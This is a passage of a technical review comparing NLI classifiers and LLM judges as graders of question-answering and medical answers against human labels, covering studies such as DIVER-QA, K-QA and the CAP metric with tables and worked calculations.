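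Chen and colleagues read 300 errors from this better-trained classifier, of which 220 were wrong rejections. In 67 of those, the answer was right but the passage didn't support it. For example, the benchmark's answer to who developed the central processing unit is John von Neumann, but the passage says only that he distributed a paper about an early computer. Rejecting that answer is a mistake when grading correctness, but not when checking whether the passage supports it. Of the 80 wrong acceptances, 49 came from an answer key that was too narrow or wrong. Chen and colleagues attributed 135 of the 300 errors (45%) to the classifier itself.

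### Five systems on Natural Questions and TriviaQA

Yao and Barbosa used entailment to sort answers from EVOUNA, a public dataset of human-graded answers. Five systems answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 rewrote each answer and its reference as statements, then tested entailment between them. An answer passed if either statement entailed the other. Yao and Barbosa also built a smaller version, in which a compressed Llama 2 model wrote the statements and a DeBERTa classifier tested entailment.

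The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answers on which each grader agreed with the human verdict. "Lexical match" looks for the exact words of the reference, and "GPT-3.5 as judge" means GPT-3.5 graded the answer directly.

| System graded | Lexical match | DeBERTa entailment | GPT-3.5 entailment | GPT-3.5 as judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-FiD | 89.7 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
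| InstructGPT | 84.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT | 80.3 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 90.1 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 82.0 | 88.1 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

The DeBERTa version averages 84.8% over the five systems, barely above lexical match at 83.9%, and does slightly worse on two of them. With about 3,000 answers per system, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points, so only the gains on ChatGPT and GPT-4 look substantial. The small overall improvement is probably the study's most important result for someone choosing a cheap grader for answers like these.

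GPT-3.5 gains about six points over lexical match when it tests entailment, but it is a large language model, so this result doesn't show how well a small NLI classifier would do. The wording of the task does seem to matter. On Bing Chat's answers, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 88.1% of the time when it tested entailment and 69.5% when it graded directly, though other prompts narrowed this gap. The entailment prompt still did better than the best of four alternatives on four of the five systems, even though the best alternative was chosen separately for each system with hindsight. It did worse on DPR-FiD, which copies short phrases from documents, so its answers need little interpretation.

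Accepting answers vaguer than the reference made little difference to agreement with human raters. When Yao and Barbosa counted these answers as wrong, agreement changed by less than a point for every system on Natural Questions and fell by up to two points on TriviaQA.

TriviaQA was also easier for lexical match, which agreed with human raters on 90–95% of answers, depending on the system. GPT-3.5 entailment agreed with them on 93–95%. Yao and Barbosa report DeBERTa results only for Natural Questions.

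Training on human verdicts helped a little. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 7,500 graded answers, covering half of the Natural Questions items, agreed with people on 92.3% of the remaining answers, compared with 90.2% for the GPT-3.5 entailment method without fine-tuning.

### DIVER-QA: an NLI model against GPT-4o

The evidence for small NLI models looks better in DIVER-QA, Balamurali and Cheng's dataset for testing graders on wordier answers. They took 120 questions from each of five benchmarks and collected 3,000 answers from five language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Three of five raters labelled each answer, and the majority label was used. The raters, who were computer science graduate students and high-school students, judged whether the answer matched the reference, so their verdicts are closer to what an entailment model estimates than a fact-checker's would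 be.

Balamurali and Cheng tested entailment in the answer-to-reference direction, both with and without an extra flag, which is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer and 0 otherwise. The flag is meant to catch correct answers that the NLI model misses when they are buried in a long response. If *s* is the entailment score and *m* is the flag, the method calculates

*z* = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*m*

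and converts *z* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). An answer passes if this exceeds 0.5. The researchers set the two weights by logistic regression on 5,000 other questions from HotpotQA, one of the five benchmarks.

The printed formula can't be complete, because neither *s* nor *m* is ever negative. With positive weights, *z* would never fall below 0 and practically every answer would pass. The fitted version presumably includes a constant. Suppose the constant is −3 and the weights are 4 and 2 (invented values). An answer with an entailment score of 0.45 then gets a probability of 0.23 without a string match and 0.69 with one, so the flag changes the verdict. The flag can also cause errors, since the reference "no" appears inside "know" and "Barcelona" appears in "Barcelona or Madrid".

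The next table compares the main graders. Balamurali and Cheng report accuracy, F1 and MCC, which together imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers. Sensitivity and specificity follow from the same figures.

| Grader | Accuracy | MCC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 83.6% | 0.65 | 81% | 91% |
| NLI model with string flag | 84.5% | 0.66 | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.64 | 82% | 87% |
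| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 | 87% | 68% |
| Accepting every answer | 73% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the NLI method matches GPT-4o's accuracy of 89.9%, but that figure is not in the results table. It also can't be an average over the five models graded, because the flagged version's accuracy ranges from 82.7% to 86.5% across them. The figures in the results table are the ones to use.

On those figures, the NLI model and GPT-4o differ by one answer out of 3,000. The flagged version leads GPT-4o by 27 answers, or 0.9 percentage points, too few to show that it is better. The study supports the claim that a small NLI model can match GPT-4o on this dataset when GPT-4o can reply only 1 or 0. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better.

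The NLI model wrongly rejected about 415 answers and wrongly accepted about 75. It was too strict because it evidently missed many real entailments, even though the answer-to-reference direction in principle lets false additions through. The string flag recovered about 45 of the rejected answers but let in nearly 20 more wrong ones. BEM, the classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers, split its errors almost evenly between the two kinds.

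Accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The better graders scored above 90% on SQuAD but only 65–74% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The study doesn't identify the reason. The graders may have handled medical vocabulary poorly, but the raters weren't required to have medical expertise, so some of the human labels may also be wrong. Two raters usually agreed on over 95% of a batch, and the lowest agreement was 88%. Balamurali and Cheng chose the questions for variety rather than at random, so the overall average reflects their particular mixture.

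Most of the older metrics in the study look very inaccurate, largely because the researchers accepted an answer only if its score exceeded 0.5, whatever the metric. Token F1, for example, measures word overlap. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of *n* words contains it once, the score is 2 / (*n* + 1). A 15-word answer gets 0.125, and any answer of three or more words fails. Token F1 accepted only about 40 of the 3,000 answers. All of those were right, but it rejected so many other correct answers that its accuracy was 29%. A lower threshold would have helped a lot. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use neural networks to measure similarity, gave identical verdicts because of the same 0.5 threshold.

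The flagged NLI method had an advantage here, since logistic regression fits a suitable cut-off. It would have been fairer to compare AUROCs, or to fit a threshold for each metric on the same HotpotQA questions. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o returned verdicts directly.

### Newer language models as judges

Few studies compare an NLI grader with recent LLM judges on the same human-labelled answers. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) does, though it is mainly about a method for answering questions about series of measurements. Two people labelled 108 open-ended answers to check the paper's NLI grader, without knowing which method had produced each answer. They agreed on 88 answers, accepting 60 and rejecting 28, and these 88 became the standard.

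The numbers of errors in this table follow from the reported agreement and acceptance rates.

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Right answers rejected (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 81.8% | 0.52 | 1 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.8% | 0.64 | 16 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 79.5% | 0.58 | 15 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1% | 0.67 | 12 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 0.79 | 3 | 5 |

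The NLI model and DeepSeek agree with people equally often, but they make mostly opposite errors. The NLI model accepts more than half of the wrong answers, while DeepSeek accepts none of them but rejects over a quarter of the right ones. When the researchers graded all 1,521 stored answers, the NLI model marked 81% correct, and the four LLM judges marked between 40% and 60% correct.

Eight of the 15 wrong acceptances involved a calculation, such as a mean, a median or the next value in a series. "The mean is 4.2" and "The mean is 4.7" are similar sentences, and an NLI model may accept one as a match for the other. Ordinary factual questions involve fewer calculations, so this sample probably exaggerates the model's leniency. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the NLI model's agreement runs from 74% to 90%. That range includes the agreement rates of three of the four LLM judges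 and nearly reaches the fourth. Dropping the 20 answers on which the two human raters disagreed will have made every grader look better.

Other recent studies report high agreement between LLM judges and people on short answers, but they don't include an NLI model. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kappa was at least 0.93 for every pairing of grader and people. However, the sample included mathematics questions, which are easy to grade. On HotpotQA, the two people had a kappa of only 0.85 with each other. *ListQA* (2026) tested a judge on 3,313 items from list answers. The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.79. A threshold on word overlap had a kappa of 0.74, so the gain over matching words can be modest even with a current LLM judge.

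These kappas are well above the NLI model's 0.52 in the time-series study, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. The order can also reverse, as in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which reports that a pipeline with an NLI classifier tracked deliberately inserted errors better than LLM judges did.

Small graders don't seem to be limited by their size. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 210 million parameters, trained on about a million sets of question, answer and reference that a larger language model had labelled as correct or incorrect. On four reading benchmarks, the classifier was 88–91% accurate. A search for the answer in a fixed format, followed by a word-overlap test, was 67–77% accurate. Two general-purpose judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters were 81–93% accurate.

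This classifier is fixed and takes little compute to run, but it learned to grade answers rather than label entailment, so its results don't apply to off-the-shelf NLI models. They suggest that training on the grading task helps, as it did for Chen and colleagues. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the larger model's labels, which matched 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations, so the classifier's agreement with people could be a few points lower or higher than these figures.

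In DIVER-QA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged answers no better than chance, with an MCC of 0.004. Balamurali and Cheng blamed the requirement to answer 1 or 0 immediately, without reasoning first. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results cast doubt on this explanation, because their judges were no more accurate when allowed to reason first than when asked for an immediate "True" or "False". The Llama result may reflect something about that model or its setup, so it is weak evidence against small language models as judges.

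### What an agreement figure depends on

Agreement depends partly on what the human labels mean. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people fact-check 400 answers from EVOUNA, the dataset that Yao and Barbosa used. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are factually incorrect. A grader could therefore match every EVOUNA label and still mark many factually correct answers as wrong.

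Feng and colleagues tested LLM judges that saw only the references, though they did not test an NLI model. The best judge, which used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave factually correct answers an average score of about 0.80 and incorrect ones 0.03. Adding facts from Wikipedia and a more detailed grading form raised these averages to 0.92 and 0.07. Much of the judge's strictness therefore seems to have come from gaps in the references, which would affect an entailment grader too.

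Agreement also depends on how often the graded system is right, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. On DIVER-QA, the NLI model accepted 81% of right answers and rejected 91% of wrong ones. At those rates, it would agree with people on about 82% of the answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, and on 87% of those from a system that is right 40% of the time. With the error rates from the time-series study, the figures would be about 96% and 67%.

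Error rates also change in practice. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on answers that ended in a fixed format and another on free-form answers. On free-form answers to the reading benchmarks, the first version was 84% accurate and the second 92%. Leaving a particular model's answers out of the training data usually lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the style of the answers seems to have mattered more than which model wrote them. An average from DIVER-QA or EVOUNA is a reasonable starting estimate for similar questions and systems, but a model that writes longer or more hedged answers needs its own sample of human labels.

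The level of agreement also doesn't show why a grader fails. Yao and Barbosa's two entailment graders differ by about five points on Natural Questions, but the graders use different models to write the statements and to test entailment, so either step could be responsible. Swapping one model at a time would separate the two effects. Reading the errors, as Chen and colleagues did, can locate the faulty step, but it is still hard to tell whether an answer failed because of its length, its wording or an extra detail. Testing one of these explanations requires changing only that feature and grading the answer again.

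## Agreement with human raters on long and specialist answers

Researchers usually grade long answers one statement at a time. When GPT-4 graded medical answers this way, it matched the majority view of three physicians on 83% of statements. Dedicated NLI models have done worse in the few studies that compare them with human raters on long texts, and most of those studies are small.

### Why length is a problem

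In K-QA, the medical benchmark behind the 83% figure, the physicians' answers average 89 words and one chatbot's average 242, compared with 22 for the premises in MultiNLI. Many NLI models also accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer input has to be cut. In *WebCiteS*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked Chinese summaries of web pages with a model that has no fixed limit, but its accuracy still fell when the input was much longer than 512 tokens. They attribute this mainly to the short texts in its training data.

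Shorter premises avoid this problem but lose context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested programs that extract claims from chatbot answers, and had to check whether each claim followed from its source text. They first gave a RoBERTa NLI model only the sentence each claim came from. For the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998, the model returned "neutral", because the name appears only in the previous sentence. When they added the question and the surrounding text, the premise often exceeded the 512-token limit, and the model performed poorly on claims that combined information from several places.

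### Combining scores from many pairs

*SummaC* (2021) argued for testing pairs of sentences instead of whole documents to detect summaries that are inconsistent with their source documents. The trained version of its method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.4%, 5% above earlier work.

Testing pairs produces many scores, which the researcher must combine into one. Suppose a reference answer about tides contains three statements and the graded answer has three sentences. Each cell in the table gives an invented entailment score, with a sentence from the graded answer as the premise and a reference statement as the hypothesis.

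| Reference statement | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon's gravity pulls on the oceans | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| The Sun's gravity also affects the tides | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Most coasts have two high tides a day | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The maximum of each row is the score of the sentence that best supports that statement. The three maxima have a mean of 0.68 and a minimum of 0.20. The simplest version of SummaC also averages maxima, but in the opposite direction. It scores each summary sentence by the document sentence that best supports it, then averages over the summary.

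Each operation has its own weakness:

- **Maximum.** It misses a statement whose support is spread over two sentences. It also gives long answers more chances to pass by mistake. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, a missing statement has a 6% chance of passing in an answer of three sentences and a 45% chance in an answer of 30.
- **Mean.** It can hide a serious error. An answer that covers nine minor points and omits a fatal drug interaction scores about 0.9.
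- **Minimum.** It is very sensitive to the model's own mistakes. If the model recognises each of ten correct statements 95% of the time, a perfect answer passes only 60% of the time.

*TRUE* (2022) compared methods like these on 11 datasets with human yes-or-no labels, which *WeCheck* (2022) groups into four tasks: summarisation, dialogue, paraphrasing and fact checking. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.815, and SummaC's method had 0.814. Averaging the scores of three different methods added 0.045 to the best single result. However, a high AUROC does not guarantee accurate verdicts, a problem that *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) addresses. Most of the tasks involved checking a text against its source, not an answer against a reference answer.

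### Splitting text into statements

A single sentence may contain several claims, so many researchers use claim decomposition to split it further. Claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the graded answer entails, and claim precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference entails. ALCE, a benchmark for long answers with citations, uses claim recall, and Deng and colleagues use both measures.

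Deng and colleagues criticise ALCE's separate check on citations because it tests whole sentences. If half of a sentence comes from one web page and half from another, neither page entails all of it. They therefore had a second model split each sentence, then compared the citations the evaluator chose with those people had chosen. With splitting, the evaluator found 82% of the citations people had chosen, up from 73%. The share of its own citations that people had also chosen stayed at 82%, so the gain did not come from a looser standard for accepting citations.

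The split can go wrong, however. Deng and colleagues used their NLI model to test whether the pieces together entailed the original sentence, and about 8% of sentences failed with the splitter they adopted. The splitter had probably dropped some information, although the NLI model may also have made mistakes.

The number of statements is also partly arbitrary. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction programs on the same 396 chatbot answers. One returned 29,036 claims and another 7,475, partly because the second found nothing to extract in most sentences. They note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". Such trivial claims are easy to support, so they raise claim precision. Two precision scores are comparable only if the same program, with the same settings, split both texts.

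### K-QA: grading against physicians' statements

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of these problems by having physicians approve every statement in advance. Its 1,212 questions came from patients on K Health, an online clinical platform, and physicians wrote answers to 201 of them. GPT-4 suggested how to split each answer into statements, and a separate group of physicians corrected the suggestions. This produced 1,589 statements, or about eight per answer.

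Some of the physicians' guidelines address errors that a program could easily make. For example, one answer recommends treating high blood pressure in diabetic patients with either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both. If the list had a separate statement for each type of drug, an answer that told patients to take both would get full marks. The guidelines therefore keep the recommendation as one statement that includes "but not both".

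The physicians then sorted the statements by importance, labelling 892 as "must have", meaning that a patient needs the information, and 697 as "nice to have". For a question about whether ringworm itches, for example, they classed general information about ringworm as nice to have.

Manes and colleagues test each statement in the answer-to-reference direction and define two measures:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer entails / all must-have statements

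hallucination rate = number of statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

Suppose a reference has four must-have and three nice-to-have statements. An answer that entails three of the must-have statements and contradicts one nice-to-have statement has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a hallucination rate of 1. Leaving out all the nice-to-have statements would not worsen either score.

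The hallucination rate counts contradicted statements, and the results table gives the average count per 100 answers. The best system's score of 15.4 therefore corresponds to about 31 contradicted statements across the 201 answers. No system's average comprehensiveness exceeded 68%, even though one chatbot wrote almost three times as many words as the physicians.

Manes and colleagues note that an empty answer gets a perfect hallucination rate because it contradicts nothing. It also gets a comprehensiveness of 0, so the two measures have to be read together. Refusals lower a system's hallucination rate in the same way. The system with the best rate declined to answer 4% of the questions, and its rate rises from 15.4 to 16.1 if those questions are left out.

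A more serious limitation is that the hallucination rate does not count false claims about anything the physicians did not mention. One model wrote that there were no known major interactions between the drugs Buspar and Zoloft. The evaluation could catch this because the physicians had written that combining them may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome. Without that warning, the same false claim would have counted as neutral. The measure therefore cannot establish that an answer is safe, which matters even more if developers use such scores to train a model.

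Writing, splitting and sorting the 201 reference answers took about 450 hours and cost roughly $29,500, or nearly $150 per answer.

### How well GPT-4 matched the physicians

K-QA used GPT-4 as its evaluator rather than a small NLI classifier. The prompt included worked examples and instructions to reason step by step before giving a verdict. To check the evaluator, Manes and colleagues randomly chose 50 model answers. Three physicians compared these answers with 402 reference statements and labelled each statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority label 83.0% of the time.

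Manes and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can perform at a level comparable to the physicians. This probably overstates GPT-4's performance slightly, because the two percentages measure different things. If the three physicians never chose three different labels, their pairwise agreement of 83.2% implies that an average physician matched the majority on about 92% of statements. That figure is inflated because each physician helped to form the majority, but it suggests that GPT-4 was somewhat less reliable than an individual physician.

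The 83.0% agreement is also weak evidence that the hallucination rate is accurate. GPT-4 counted between 15 and 57 contradicted statements per 100 answers, depending on the system. At that rate, a sample of 50 answers would contain roughly 8 to 28 contradictions among its 402 statements, and an evaluator that missed all of them would lose at most about seven percentage points of agreement. Validating the hallucination rate would require separate figures for the statements that physicians labelled as contradicted, and probably a larger sample.

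The margin of error on GPT-4's agreement would be nearly four percentage points if the statements were independent. It is wider because about eight statements come from each answer, and an unusual answer can affect all of them.

### Weaker agreement in other studies

In *TRACSUM*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) used similar measures to grade short summaries of medical abstracts about melanoma. Each summary covered one of seven topics, such as side effects or treatment duration, and had to cite sentences from the abstract. The researchers calculated claim recall and precision against a reference summary, as well as citation recall and precision. Their main evaluator was the NLI model from TRUE.

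An annotator followed the same grading procedure on summaries of ten abstracts. Averaged over the four measures, the Spearman correlation between the NLI model's scores and the annotator's was 0.61. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71 when Mistral-Large replaced the NLI model, and 0.80 when GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o did better partly because it could interpret abbreviations. One reference reported that 27 participants were randomised to radiation therapy. GPT-4o classified "27 participants were assigned to the RT group" as entailed by this, while the other two evaluators did not.

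Some disagreements may reflect lenient annotation instead of a weak model. In one case, the reference stated that a study included 533 patients, and the summary stated that 533 patients received two named drugs. The annotator accepted the summary because the number appeared in the reference. The NLI model rejected it, which is correct if the test was whether the reference entailed the summary, since the reference did not mention the drugs.

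Ten abstracts with seven topics each give at most 70 summaries. If all 70 were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.61 would run from about 0.44 to 0.74. The true interval is probably wider, because the difficulties of an abstract affect all of its summaries.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports the weakest agreement. Three language models summarised 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small DeBERTa classifier tested each sentence of a summary against the trial's record, and the summary's score was the mean over its sentences. One annotator rated 51 summaries for accuracy, coverage, safety information, statistics, unsupported claims and selective reporting. The entailment score correlated with the overall human rating at 0.30 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53).

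For unsupported claims, the most common fault in the summaries, the correlation was −0.06. This is surprising because an entailment test should detect claims that the record does not support. Williams argues that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score if it does not contradict the record. But a good NLI model should label such a claim "neutral", so the problem seems to lie in this classifier or in how the study used it. Trial records are much longer and more technical than ordinary NLI premises, and averaging over sentences can hide a single invented claim. The classifier also gave very low scores overall, averaging 0.16 to 0.25 for the three language models. With only 51 summaries, the interval for unsupported claims runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a weak positive relationship remains possible.

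Metropolitansky and Larson checked their evaluators on 80 claims, 20 from each extraction program, which they labelled themselves. The number of conflicts with their labels depended heavily on the set-up:

| Evaluator | Premise | Conflicts (of 80) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa NLI model | Source sentence only | 32 | 60% |
| RoBERTa NLI model | Question, context and source sentence | 12 | 85% |
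| GPT-4o with a written prompt | Question, context and source sentence | 5 | 94% |

Adding context removed 20 of the NLI model's 32 conflicts without changing its weights. The remaining gap, 12 conflicts against GPT-4o's five, is less certain because its significance depends on how many conflicts the two models share. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all five of GPT-4o's conflicts were also among the NLI model's 12 (p ≈ 0.02), but it could easily be chance if none were (p ≈ 0.14).

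### Blind spots in questions about patient records

In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) graded answers to questions about hospital records by comparing each answer with an expert-approved reference. They used several measures, including an NLI model adapted to medical text and an LLM judge, and then read cases in which the measures disagreed.

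The NLI model was sensitive to negation, hedging and unusual phrasing. In one case it scored "no risk" against "low acute risk" as a contradiction, while the LLM judge marked the answer correct. In another, a different description of a medical mechanism lowered the entailment score. The judge's correctness score did not penalize unsupported additions if the main claim was right, and word-overlap measures gave low scores to short correct answers when the reference was long.

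Some of these disagreements may not be NLI errors. "No risk" and "low risk" conflict if read literally, and the difference could matter to a clinician. AlMannaa and colleagues do not report how often the NLI model agrees with human raters, so their study identifies possible errors but not how common they are. The number of disagreements also depends on the judge. They found 113 answers that Qwen2.5-32B rated highly but the NLI model scored as strong contradictions, and 318 when Prometheus was the judge.

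The measures also diverged when answers included extra information. On questions that required combining several hospital notes, the reasoning model QwQ had higher average correctness than Qwen2.5-32B (0.81 against 0.77) but slightly lower average entailment (0.60 against 0.63). AlMannaa and colleagues attribute this to compatible details missing from the reference. The judge's instructions allowed such details, but the entailment score penalised them.

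### Matching statements in stages

The reference and the answer may each contain dozens of statements, and sometimes it takes several statements in the answer to support one in the reference. Testing every combination is impractical. A researcher could give a language model both lists of statements in one long prompt, but *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) found that the model then often matched reference statements to themselves or to unrelated statements on the same topic.

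In their alternative, a program splits both texts into self-contained facts, then uses word overlap to find a few facts in the answer that might match each reference fact. A language model checks whether any of these facts, alone or together, entail the reference fact. If not, the program looks for new candidates with a similar meaning, and the model checks again. Because the model can combine facts, this method can recognise support that a simple maximum over pairs would miss.

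The researchers themselves labelled 80 pairs from each of two benchmarks, QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, and ExpertQA, whose answers are paragraphs on specialist questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 agreed well with their majority labels, with a kappa of 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA. The researchers therefore used Llama's labels as the standard in a larger comparison, which also included RoMQA, another list benchmark. The table gives each method's F1 on 900 cases per benchmark.

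| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one long prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, in stages | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, in stages | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The staged method improved Gemini's scores on all three benchmarks, so how a study organises the comparison can matter as much as which model it uses. But these scores measure agreement with Llama, and only indirectly agreement with people. Even the best method did far worse on ExpertQA than on the lists.

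Ardestani and colleagues also examined 50 difficult cases from each benchmark. The search for candidates missed a valid match in 2–4% of cases, so most errors came from the entailment check. Gemini wrongly accepted 28% of cases on every benchmark, often because the answer was too general or lacked a required date. Qwen wrongly accepted 6–14% but rejected more valid matches than Gemini did, especially when specialists used different terms for the same thing.

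When Llama and the other language models disagreed with the majority of human raters, the raters were usually more lenient. For example, one answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but omitted Luzerne County, which was in the reference. The human raters accepted the answer, but the models rejected it. The models were correct under strict entailment, though a user might well prefer the human verdict.

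### Why the results differ

The next table lists the studies that compared an evaluator directly with human labels. "Reference" means the graded text was compared with a human-approved answer or summary, and "source" means it was compared with the text it was based on.

| Study | Compared with | Evaluator | Human-labelled sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manes and colleagues | Reference | GPT-4 | 402 statements from 50 answers | 83.0% agreement |
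| Ardestani and colleagues | Reference | Llama 3.3 70B | 80 pairs from each of two benchmarks | Kappa 0.87 and 0.82 |
| Chu and colleagues | Reference, and source for citations | TRUE's NLI model | Ten abstracts | Correlation 0.61 |
| Chu and colleagues | Reference, and source for citations | GPT-4o | The same ten abstracts | Correlation 0.80 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Source | RoBERTa NLI model with context | 80 claims | 85% agreement |
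| Metropolitansky and Larson | Source | GPT-4o | The same 80 claims | 94% agreement |
| Williams | Source | Small DeBERTa NLI model | 51 summaries | Correlation 0.30 |

Chu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of evaluator matters, because they changed the evaluator while keeping the summaries and human scores the same. Size is only one possible explanation for the difference. TRUE's NLI model is already large for an NLI classifier, and GPT-4o also differs from it in training and in the instructions it can follow.

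Some of the variation comes from the unit of measurement. An agreement of 83% per statement looks much better than a correlation of 0.61 per summary, but the evaluators may be similarly good. Suppose that 60% of reference statements are covered, and that an evaluator judges each statement correctly 83% of the time. If the statements and the errors are independent, the correlation between its scores and human scores for whole answers is about 0.65, however many statements each answer has. The correlation would be higher if some answers were much better than others. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation for TRUE's model in the melanoma study was 0.58, not far below 0.65.

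An evaluator that agrees well with human raters on individual statements can still be unreliable on whole answers. K-QA answers have between four and five must-have statements on average. If an evaluator is right about each statement 83% of the time, it is right about all four statements in only 47% of four-statement answers. An average over many answers can be fairly accurate if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, but that does not help a doctor who needs to know whether a particular answer omits something essential.

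The effect of the subject is harder to isolate. The staged method's F1 fell from 0.91 on QAMPARI to 0.55 on ExpertQA, but ExpertQA's answers are paragraphs rather than lists, as well as being more specialised. Some evidence suggests that narrow training data hurts small models more than large ones. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) compared models trained on MultiNLI with models trained on artificial examples from many domains. On the TRUE datasets, the broader training improved AUROC by an average of 8.6% for the smallest model and 3.0% for the largest. A small classifier might therefore work better for a specialist user if it is first trained on suitable examples.

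An evaluator is right to reject a claim in a summary that the source document does not support, but a claim in an answer may still be true if the reference omits it. Studies of summaries can therefore show how well a model handles long and technical premises, but they leave out the errors that incomplete references cause, so a good result on source documents does not show that a model can grade answers against references equally well.

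None of these studies compares a small NLI classifier with experts, statement by statement, on long answers graded against a written reference. GPT-4's result in K-QA comes closest, but it supports the method of splitting answers into statements more than the use of a small classifier to carry it out. The human-labelled samples are also too small to give reliable error rates for particular kinds of statement, such as drug doses, negations or warnings. In two of the studies, the researchers labelled the samples themselves, so their labels may follow the evaluator's instructions more closely than an outsider's would.

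## Controlled tests that change one feature of the answer

To find out why a grader fails, researchers can write versions of an answer that differ in a known way and check whether the score changes as it should. NLI models usually detect swapped names and reversed claims in these tests. They do badly on correct answers that contain different information from the reference, partly because of the formulas that turn their probabilities into a score. These tests are good evidence of what causes an error, because the researcher controls what changes. But the researcher also chooses how many answers of each kind to include, so the tests don't show how often the error occurs in practice.

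### Eight kinds of answer

In September 2026, Yotkova and colleagues published a test of this kind, together with an NLI metric called CAP (Context-Aware Precision). They took questions from three multiple-choice exam datasets, ranging from primary school to undergraduate level, and removed the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote answers to order, following a separate instruction for each of eight classes. The researchers ranked the classes like this:

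1. Exact answers, equivalent answers (the same meaning in other words) and alternative answers (different from the reference but also correct)
2. Correct answers with valid extra detail
3. Partial answers, which leave out some of the reference
4. Correct answers with false extra detail
5. Wrong answers
6. Answers that contradict the reference or the question

The dataset has 8,827 answers, spread almost evenly over the classes. People relabelled 1,638 of them and mostly agreed with the intended classes, with a kappa of 0.78. Only one person labelled each answer, so the study doesn't measure how well two people would agree.

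The classes differ in more than correctness. For example, an answer with extra detail is usually longer than one without, so a low score for that class could partly reflect length.

### Computing a CAP score

CAP first turns the reference and the graded answer into full sentences, then runs an NLI model in both directions. Each direction gets full credit for entailment and partial credit for neutral:

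direction score = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

The final score gives most of the weight to the reference-to-answer direction:

CAP = 0.85 × reference-to-answer score + 0.15 × answer-to-reference score

Take the question about the 1992 Olympics again, with the reference "Barcelona" and the vague answer "A city in Spain". The reference entails this answer, so suppose the model gives 0.96 to entailment and 0.03 to neutral in that direction. The answer doesn't entail the reference, so suppose the model gives 0.05 to entailment and 0.90 to neutral in the other. Then:

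- reference-to-answer score: 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.03 ≈ 0.97
- answer-to-reference score: 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.32
- CAP: 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.32 ≈ 0.87

For "Barcelona, and the Games opened on 25 July", the two entailment directions are reversed. With the same probabilities, CAP is 0.85 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 0.97, or about 0.42, so the vague answer scores twice as high as the complete and correct one.

### How well CAP follows the ranking

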